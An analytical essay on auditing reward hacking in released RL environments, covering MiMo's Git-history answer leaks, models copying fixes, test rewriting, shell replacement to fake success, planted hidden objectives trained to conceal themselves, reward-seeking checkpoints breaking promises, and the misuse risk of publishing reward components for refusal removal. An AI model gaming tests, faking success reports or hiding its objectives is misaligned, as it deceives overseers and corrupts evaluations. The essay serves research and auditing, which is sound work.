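In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported that two-thirds of the coding tasks released with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 still had the answer in their Git history, and that MiMo found it. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 3,000 tasks, about 2,000 leak their answers. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) repeat the figure in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*. They blame much of the reward hacking at Chinese laboratories on unreliable environments from data vendors, though they don't trace Xiaomi's leak to a vendor. They are also proposing to do such audits themselves.

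The finding is awkward for Xiaomi because *MiMo-V2.6* describes unusually thorough defences against such leaks. The researchers say they removed later commits, build logs, leftover patches and compiled files, cleaned caches and cut the containers off from the network. They then had a "hack agent" look for remaining leaks, fixed what it found and reran it until it found no working exploit in any environment.

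Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained MiMo on corrected versions of earlier attempts in which it had cheated. During the run, they audited rollouts for new shortcuts, and the coding grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run for both large models.

Vals AI's finding shows that this description does not fit the released copies, but it is much weaker evidence about the copies that trained Pro and Flash. The most likely explanation is that the public tasks skipped the cleaning, or that Xiaomi's packaging undid it. Later commits are among the best-known leaks of this kind, and a hack agent that missed them in two-thirds of tasks would have been nearly useless. But this explanation is an inference from Xiaomi's own account, and nobody outside the company can test it without a production container or logged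 production rollouts.

If two-thirds of the coding tasks, which made up 68% of the production mixture, had leaked answers, the answer would have been within reach in up to 45% of all rollouts. A total hack rate under 2% would then mean that the policy used the answer in fewer than about one in twenty of those rollouts, or that the audits missed most of the cases. Either is possible, because a policy that rarely looks at history would leave many leaks unused, and the number of "confirmed" hacks is a lower bound.

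The leak is much more relevant to the 9B model, which trained on the released environments. Unless Xiaomi published a different copy from the one it used, that model could access the answers during training. During reinforcement learning, its score rose from 51.6 to 59.9 on Xiaomi's internal coding benchmark and from 44.6 to 47.6 on the public SWE-bench Pro. The internal benchmark follows the same task distribution as the training set and may share its leaks. Some of the larger gain could therefore come from the model getting better at finding leaked answers rather than at programming, although a benchmark that resembles the training tasks would normally show a larger gain anyway. Rollouts from that run would show whether finding leaked answers contributed to the gain.

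Anyone else who trains on the tasks as published has the same problem, including the developers of Avalon-M1 unless they cleaned the history first.

### How many tasks to check

Automatic checks can cover all 3,000 tasks, but a check that needs a person usually can't. Suppose an auditor draws 100 tasks at random, inspects each by hand and finds that 67 leak. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, is

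(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.67 and n = 100, it runs from about 57% to 75%. The auditor can safely say that most tasks leak, but not that exactly two-thirds do. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points either way would take about 340 tasks.

If none of the 100 sampled tasks leaks its answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 90 tasks in a set of 3,000.

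These ranges hold only for a random sample. The first 100 tasks in a file may all come from a few code repositories prepared by one script, in which case they would tend to leak or not leak together. An auditor who suspects this should sample across repositories and report the rate for each source. Leakage can also depend on when the environment was downloaded. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed future commit history from their container images, but Cursor's copies predated that fix and still leaked.

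### From leaks to exploitation

A leak rate describes the tasks. Whether a policy uses the leaks is a fact about its behaviour, and only rollouts can show it.

Suppose the auditor runs a policy eight times on each of the 67 leaking tasks, for 536 rollouts. The auditor finds from the logs that the policy opened the stored fix in 54 rollouts, 48 of which passed. Of the other 482 rollouts, 145 passed. The leak rate in the sample is 67%, but the policy exploited a leak in only 10% of these rollouts. Those 54 rollouts produced 48 of the 193 passes, or 25% of the reward on these tasks. The 25% is the most useful of the three percentages for predicting what training will reinforce.

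Programmers consult a project's history for good reasons, so opening it isn't cheating in itself. The auditor has to establish from the logs that the policy viewed the later fix and then used it. A patch that closely matches the original fix isn't proof, because the model may have memorised that fix in pre-training. Rollouts on the same task also tend to be similar, so 536 rollouts provide less information than rollouts on 536 separate tasks would.

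Cursor's study is a good example of this kind of measurement. An auditing agent read 731 rollouts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing which had passed. It found that the model had looked up the fix on the public web in 57% of rollouts and taken it from the Git history in 9%. In 63% of the successful rollouts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes at once, so neither drop measures the effect of the history alone. The 9% figure is also a poor guide to a container without web access, like MiMo's, because a model that had been looking up fixes on the web might turn to the history instead.

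Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the amount of copying might suggest. If 63% of its successes came from retrieved fixes, those successes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, yet sealing the leaks lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without help. A benchmark user might find that reassuring, but it would be less reassuring in training, where every one of those lookups would have earned a reward.

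The same leaks also affected models very differently. These are results from SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark that covers several programming languages:

| Model, with its reasoning setting | Usual set-up | Sealed and restricted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (medium) | 81.9% | 77.8% | 4.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
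| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

An auditor who had tested only Opus 4.6 could have concluded that the leaks were harmless. Newer models don't always cheat more, however. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Jain notes that attempts to cheat became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

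To find out what a policy would learn from a released environment, an auditor should run the policy that will be trained on it, with the intended prompt and harness, and repeat the measurement at later checkpoints. Running each task with the leak and again with only the leak removed shows how much of the score depends on the leak. To interpret Vals AI's finding that MiMo used the history, readers most need to know which MiMo model ran, in which harness, and in what share of its rollouts it used the history.

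## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its rewards

Suppose a released reward favours some behaviour, and the released model shows that behaviour. To say that the reward caused it is to say that the model would behave differently if the reward had been different. An auditor can test this claim in four steps:

1. Predict a specific behaviour from the reward, before looking at the final model.
2. Measure the behaviour in the checkpoints from just before and just after reinforcement learning.
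3. Repeat the training with that reward changed and everything else the same.
4. Check whether earlier fine-tuning supplied the behaviour.

An auditor should make the prediction before examining the final model. A large set of reward components favours so many behaviours that an auditor who starts from the final model will nearly always find a component that fits.

For example, suppose a judge gives a coding agent extra credit for confident reports, and the auditor predicts that the model will claim its tests passed when it never ran them. The model does this in 4% of rollouts before reinforcement learning and 31% after. When the auditor repeats the training without the extra credit, the rate ends at 13%, so the extra credit accounts for about 18 percentage points of the 27-point rise and the rest of the training for about 9. One rerun isn't enough, because runs with identical rewards but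 different random seeds can end far apart. If three reruns ended at 8%, 13% and 29%, the 18-point difference could be due to the random seeds.

Vals AI found that MiMo's released coding tasks leak their answers. Researchers could test the effect of this leak on a small model by training the 9B checkpoint twice, once with the later commits and once without them.

### Predicting behaviour from a table of payoffs

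Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, made such predictions for rewards that pay for a claim no checker can confirm. In one task, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. The payoffs are:

| Program | "Correct" | "Buggy", with a working counterexample | "Buggy", with a failed counterexample |
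|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bug | b | r | 0 |
| Has no bug | b | Impossible | 0 |

On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. An honest attempt pays r only if the counterexample works. If this happens with probability p, the attempt is worth p × r on average, and GRPO reinforces whichever answer pays more than the group's average. Honesty should therefore survive when

p × r / b > 1

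One of their code models started with p = 0.735. If b is 0.5, r has to be above 0.68 for that model to stay honest.

They tested this rule in seven conditions, with two code models, four versions of a logic task, and a maths task in which the safe answer was "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest verdict on 20% or fewer of the relevant items.

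Some runs below the threshold also stayed honest. Training against a real checker makes a model better at producing valid counterexamples, so p can rise past the threshold before bluffs replace the honest attempts. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov used a "lottery" reward, which rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Its expected reward matched the checker's at the start but did not increase as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, compared with two of the checked runs.

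Before the runs finished, they also recorded a forecast that each of three checked runs had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering and that every lottery run would collapse. No checked run recovered, and every lottery run collapsed. The forecast implied a 66% to 88% chance that none of the three checked runs would recover, so that part was an easy test. The forecast that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs is better evidence. The checked runs ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

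The payoff table can still mislead an auditor who has nothing else:

- **Timing.** In code runs with a ratio of 1.25, honesty first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Updates on bug-free programs, where "correct" is the right answer, had also pushed the model toward "correct" on buggy ones.
- **Spillover.** At a ratio of 3, the two code models began to call good programs buggy. The share they correctly passed fell from 80% and 74% to 45% and 52%.
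- **History.** On the harder logic task, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 ended 20% to 47% honest. Under the same payoffs, models that had first trained with rewards only for valid certificates ended 78% to 82% honest.

An auditor therefore needs the starting checkpoint, the reward values and the order in which they changed. The auditor also needs the update formula, because dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold. All of these models were small, and many of the conditions were run only once or twice.

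### When a model learns a rewarded shortcut

A reward can favour a behaviour that the policy never finds. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments on how quickly a small Llama model with about 1 billion parameters learned a shortcut that its prompt didn't mention. Part of the reward depended on the visible task, and part on whether the text contained a hidden keyword:

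reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

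"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The experiment doesn't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that no shortcut is too rare to be learned. With 128 texts per step, a word that appears in 0.16% of them turns up about once every five steps. A behaviour that appears once in a million texts would have about a 1% chance of occurring at all in a run of this length. Lyu and colleagues' base policy likewise didn't learn any of the exploitable patterns that it almost never produced.

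The difficulty of the visible task also affected how quickly the model picked up the keyword. With the keyword "silver", it took 77 steps for half the texts to contain it when the visible task was hard but improvable, 38 when the task was nearly impossible, and 47 when the model could already do it perfectly. At both extremes, the visible scores in a group are tied, so only the keyword affects the update.

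An added rule can therefore backfire. Prime Intellect's staff banned the letter "v", which appears in the keyword "silver", and the model took up the keyword more readily. The ban made a high visible score much harder to reach, because many ordinary words contain a "v". The staff report a single figure for most configurations, so small differences between configurations may be noise.

Some side effects would be hard to guess from the reward. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories that mentioned "iron" by 20 percentage points and the share that mentioned "seven" by 12, apparently because the model switched to a different kind of story. An auditor who noticed only the increase in "iron" would find no scoring rule about that word. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest tale, changed little else.

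One of these runs cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes, so at this scale an auditor can afford many reruns.

### Gains from random rewards

Comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning shows that training changed the model, but not that the content of the reward caused the change. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, some of which were useless as guides to the right answer.

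| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The result with random rewards suggests that information about correctness added about 8 of the 29 points. An auditor who knew only that the model had trained against an answer checker would credit the checker with all 29. On AIME 2025, whose questions were too new to be in any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

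Part of the gain came from Qwen writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its solutions already included code. It wrote this code as part of its reasoning but could not run it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. The share with code rose above 90% even under useless rewards. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, raising the share to 100% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is about half of the gain from the coin-toss reward, so something else must have changed too.

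Researchers disagree about what caused the effect. Shao and colleagues now attribute it to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify habits that are already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to benchmark questions in Qwen's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also reports memorisation in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. It found that on an uncontaminated benchmark, correct, incorrect and random rewards all led to a small improvement on the same questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account and argues that random rewards mostly change how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

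The most useful experiment for an auditor is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical saved answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. One checkpoint came from the end of pre-training and the other from slightly later, after the developer had switched to more carefully selected data. On answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The arithmetic problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation. The best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the averages show that most runs gained far less.

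Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning. When trained with the same reward for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. The same reward can therefore have different effects on models that start with similar scores.

In the rerun in step 3, an auditor can therefore either delete a reward or shuffle it among the answers to each prompt. Shuffling keeps the average reward the same, but the reward for each answer no longer depends on what the model wrote. If the behaviour still becomes more common, what the reward measured probably didn't cause the increase.

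### Causes from before reinforcement learning

A rerun can show that a reward was necessary for a behaviour without showing where the behaviour started. In the Countdown-Code experiments, a model can pass by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with its files. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat.

They then fine-tuned models on puzzle solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common, they kept only solutions that passed the tests, but a solution that rewrites the tests also passes. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples they kept (roughly 190) were cheats.

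The models almost never cheated immediately after this fine-tuning, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated when trained with reinforcement learning alone, ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't cheat.

The cheating required both the exploitable test and the fine-tuning, because the same test had not led the same model to cheat without the fine-tuning. An auditor who compared only the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would see cheating rise from about 0% to 96% and blame the test alone.

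A further experiment by Khalifa and colleagues makes it less plausible that some other effect of fine-tuning on 15,599 examples made the model more likely to cheat. They fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each and varied only the share of cheats. With 5% cheats, cheating began later than with 10% or 20%, and in two of the three models it also levelled off at a lower rate.

The kind of cheating also pointed to its source. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model almost always rewrote the test so that it returned True, as some of the o4-mini examples did. A 3B model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, and never touched the test. An auditor who finds a distinctive exploit in a model's rollouts should therefore search the fine-tuning data for the same exploit, using a stricter verifier than the one the developer used to filter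 that data.

The o4-mini examples are a case of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. A student can inherit habits from rewards that it never received. These Qwen models picked up o4-mini's cheating from its text, without any training on OpenAI's rewards. The same could be true of MiMo's 9B model, which learned from MiMo-generated data before its own reinforcement learning. If it has an odd habit, the cause could be a production reward that Xiaomi didn't release.

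To separate these causes, an auditor needs the student's checkpoints from before distillation, after distillation and after its own reinforcement learning. If the habit is already present after distillation, the student's own rewards didn't create it, though they may have strengthened it. If the habit appears only later, the auditor still has to search the teacher's text, as the Countdown-Code results show.

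### What open components let others test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models trained in its production coding environments that had learned to cheat there also misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. Other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment because Anthropic had not published the environments or the weights.

In March 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a reproduction with open components. They used the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3 and the 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS. OLMo 3's published intermediate checkpoints were particularly useful because Anthropic's method adds training text between pre-training and fine-tuning. The environments were programming-contest problems that the researchers had made vulnerable to three hacks, including ending the program early with a code that signals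 success.

The researchers told the models about the hacks in one of two ways. In some runs, they described the hacks in the prompt but asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings. In other runs, they fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks, then gave it no hints during reinforcement learning. Both OLMo models learned to hack this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

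The wider misbehaviour did occur, but it varied across tests and runs. Averaged over six tests, misalignment rates were 4.0% to 6.4% in the most affected prompted runs and 5.7% to 12.8% in the OLMo runs that used documents. Most of the increase came from one test, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the 7B model that differed only in their random seed scored 65% and 39% on that test.

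AISI's researchers also ran the control from step 3, repeating the training with the hacks disabled. The 32B OLMo model was clearly more misaligned when it could hack. The difference was less clear for the 7B model, because the control had also become more misaligned. Step 4 mattered too, because fine-tuning on the documents raised misalignment in OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiment. Some of the effect therefore can't have come from the reward.

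Later in 2026, two fellows in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, ran a different version with GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They used more varied coding environments and left the models to discover the hacks themselves, which both did. GPT-OSS even replaced the computer's command shell with a program that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks but not to others that the fellows had expected the models to exploit.

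Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before this training. The fellows then continued training with prompts that described reward hacking as evil, hoping that a model that hacked anyway would see itself as bad. This made almost no difference. The fellows published the trained models and some checkpoints, but they share the full environment code only on request.

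| | Anthropic | AISI | MATS fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B |
| Environments | Production coding tasks | Contest problems with three hacks | Varied coding tasks with many hacks |
| How models learned of the hacks | Documents or prompts | Documents or prompts | Trial and error |
| Wider misalignment | Strong and consistent | Some, varying by model and run | Almost none |

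These experiments differ in too many ways to tell yet which difference matters. The documents could plausibly matter, because a model may learn from them to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Anthropic and AISI also found some misalignment when they used prompts instead of documents, but the prompts named the hacks too and may have had the same effect.

The choice of model may also matter, because GPT-OSS showed little wider misalignment in either open study. However, the fellows could make both of their models, including GPT-OSS, broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad examples. They also suggest that training on a wide range of hacks may teach a model separate tricks instead of a general character, although Anthropic's production tasks were probably varied too. The fellows' training may also have been too weak. A good next experiment would be to add the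 documents to the fellows' set-up and change nothing else.

Until someone settles this, an auditor who finds exploitable environments and a model that exploits them has good evidence of reward hacking, but not of wider misalignment.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors can also practise on a model whose hidden objective is already known. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this, then had four teams investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data.

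They first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or add chocolate to recipes. They then used DPO on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases, leaving out pairs that involved any of five particular biases. A final round of DPO trained the model not to admit that it was exploiting the biases.

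The model also exploited the five biases that its DPO pairs had left out, which it knew about only from the documents. This is better evidence of a general objective than tests on the biases it had trained on, because a model that had only learned separately rewarded habits would not have exploited those five. Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone generalised less well.

Questioning the model worked only before the concealment training. Afterwards, the model almost never admitted its objective to an automated interrogator, even when the interrogator knew the biases. Marks and colleagues had more success with two other methods. Asking their model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of an assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were nearly zero.

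Sheshadri and colleagues also analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits them into simpler features. One feature became active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to text about chemistry and technology. They didn't run an auditing game of their own, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped someone who wasn't already looking for biases.

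An auditor who has the actual reward model doesn't have to rely on what the policy says about itself. The auditor can use matched-pair tests to list what the reward model favours, then check whether the policy does each of those things, including on tasks unlike those in its training. The exercise was easier than real audits in one respect, because the researchers had planted a coherent objective. An ordinary policy has usually not been trained on a description of its reward model's flaws.

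### Whether the reward became the goal

A reward can cause a behaviour without becoming what the model is trying to get. The gradient step makes rewarded outputs more likely, whatever led the model to produce them. Turner argued in 2022 that a model can therefore reliably earn high reward without representing reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and still did so when the coin was somewhere else.

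A coding model that reliably passes tests could be trying to help the user, trying to satisfy the grader, or following habits that happened to pass. As long as the grader rewards good work, all three produce much the same code. Checking for reward hacking doesn't settle which one it is, because a model can learn one exploit without being a reward-seeker, and a reward-seeker might behave well if it thought the grader would reward that.

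In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about the grader and measuring whether its behaviour changes to match. They fine-tune two copies of the model on synthetic documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. A model that serves its users should follow the users' preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader's. The two preferences have to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

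They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints favoured the grader more when it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

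| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model reward-seeking, but it comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports that the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. If an auditor tried it on a new model and found no effect, the reason might be that the documents hadn't changed the model's beliefs.

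The paper also covers two models that the AI safety group Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests, one from GPT-OSS 120B and the other from Kimi K2.5, the same bases that the MATS fellows used. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. The fellows thought their own models had learned a set of tricks with only a slight drive to use them. The two interpretations may be compatible, since short Python tasks resemble the coding environments in which such models learn to hack, while the fellows' models did worst in less familiar settings.

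A large shift still doesn't show the model's ultimate goal. The model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being retrained, and both count as reward-seeking under the test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

Rewards can also change what a model reports without removing the relevant information from its activations. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on their starting model's activations to tell which of the logic problems had a proof. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing and stopped giving the honest answer. The classifier still ranked pairs of provable and unprovable problems correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

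Outsiders can run the contrastive test on any open-weight model they can fine-tune. Fine-tuning each copy takes about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, which is little compared with the original training. To find out whether the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, as it did in o3, they also need checkpoints from several points in the run. Most developers who publish checkpoints release only those from the beginning and end.

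## Judging how much released components help someone train a harmful model

Anyone who can download a reward model or an environment can use it to train a model, whatever their aims. A developer deciding whether to publish one therefore needs to estimate its marginal risk, which is the additional harm that the release would make possible.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out six steps for judging how much a release adds to the risk of misuse. The analyst names the harm and who might cause it, describes the existing risk, lists current defences, looks for evidence that the release adds to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the result. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found that five lacked at least one. The studies of cyberattacks and of biological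 threats both lacked evidence of added risk, so they don't establish how large that risk is.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made the same comparison in its 2024 report on open weights, and advised the government to monitor them instead of restricting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses marginal risk, but warns that small increases can add up. Suppose ten developers each publish a set of hacking tasks, and each set raises a model's success rate by 2 points over what the earlier sets allowed. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the ten sets together add 20 points. An analyst can detect this by also comparing the success rate after each release with the rate on a fixed past date.

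Most published work applies the method to model weights. Applying it to reward components means counting the weights among the things the actor already has, which changes many of the answers.

### Who could use the components, and what they already have

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sorts potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users run whatever they can download. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

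Ordinary users have no direct use for a reward model or an environment, because they don't train models. Well-resourced actors can usually make their own. Most of the added risk therefore comes from skilled developers and professional teams. Ordinary users can still add to the risk by running a modified model that a single team has published.

All four groups can already download models with considerable hacking ability. In July 2026, the British and American government AI institutes tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the best earlier open model and 28.5 for the leading US models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone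 directed it to and gave it initial access. In an analysis quoted by Import AI (2026), the UK institute found that earlier open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

### Removing refusals

A safety reward model gives harmful answers low scores. Developers use these scores to train a model away from harmful answers, but someone could use the same scores to train a model to produce them. Nobody can therefore publish a safety reward model that can be used only to make models safer.

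Even so, publishing it probably adds little risk, because people can remove refusals more easily without any published reward components. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens it by accident. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that limited harmful fine-tuning can substantially weaken a model's safeguards. Harmfulness scores are also already available, since several developers publish separate safety models alongside their main ones, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

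A model may have no refusals to remove in some domains. Kimi K3 helped the government testers develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and carry out attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The best evidence for a larger risk comes from a defensive study, *Token Buncher* (2025), by Feng, Wei and colleagues. They found that, with the same computing power, harmful reinforcement learning overcame refusals more effectively than supervised fine-tuning and preserved more of the model's general ability. Someone who wanted a capable model without refusals would therefore have a reason to prefer reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score the model's outputs. But the study compares two training methods and assumes attackers can build or adapt a reward model themselves, so it doesn't show how much a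 ready-made one would help them.

This assessment could change if developers learn to make open models that resist supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might then be the easiest method, and a published harmfulness score would be more useful to an attacker. Feng and colleagues found that defences designed to stop supervised fine-tuning did little against reinforcement learning. Their own defence lowered a measure of harmful behaviour by 52.4% on average, compared with 6.4% for earlier ones, so developers may be able to block both methods.

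### Adding dangerous skill

Removing a model's refusals gives people access to skills it already has, but making it better at a dangerous task requires examples to practice on and a way to score its attempts. A reward model trained on people's preferences is little help because its scores don't measure whether an attack works, whereas an environment can run the attack and check the result.

These environments are expensive to build, largely because reliable scoring is difficult. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, using free data from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that tests open-source software for bugs and has recorded tens of thousands of confirmed cases. But a large program can crash in dozens of ways, and the verifier has to recognise the crash that the task asks for. *MiMo-V2.6* describes faults in an existing benchmark for the same skill. The benchmark's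 scoring can reject a correct answer if the official fix was incomplete, and some of its task descriptions are too vague or wrong.

Xiaomi has already done this work for the roughly 1,000 cybersecurity tasks in the MiMo release, whether or not Pro and Flash trained on them. If cybersecurity's 4% share of production training refers to prompts, Pro trained on about 1,900 cybersecurity prompts in its whole run, counting repeats, so the released set is substantial by comparison.

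Xiaomi's results for its 9B model give a rough idea of how much training on the released tasks can improve a model. The original Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.7 on Xiaomi's internal vulnerability benchmark. Fine-tuning on MiMo's outputs raised the score to 31.3, and reinforcement learning on the released tasks raised it to 47.0. The tasks account for 15.7 of the 41.3 points gained, or 38%. Anyone can get the other 62% without any training by downloading the fine-tuned checkpoint.

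The 15.7-point gain doesn't measure marginal risk, because it is relative to a model with no further training, and an attacker could have trained on something else. If tasks that were already public would have added 12 points, Xiaomi's release would be responsible for only 3.7. The gain may also be smaller on other hacking tasks, since the benchmark contains the same kind of tasks as the training set.

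### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a rare comparison with and without cybersecurity training. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in mid-training (a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight version and kept the general coding tasks. It announced that version in October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November.

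It then tested the model on writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

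The full version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the released version kept 47.7 of them, or 83%. Most of the new hacking ability therefore came from training that Moonshot did not classify as security-related. Removing the security-related training still doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

The cut also matters for marginal risk because it moved the model's score on this test from above DeepSeek's to below it. The full version would have raised the best score among these open models by 4.8 points, while the released version didn't raise it.

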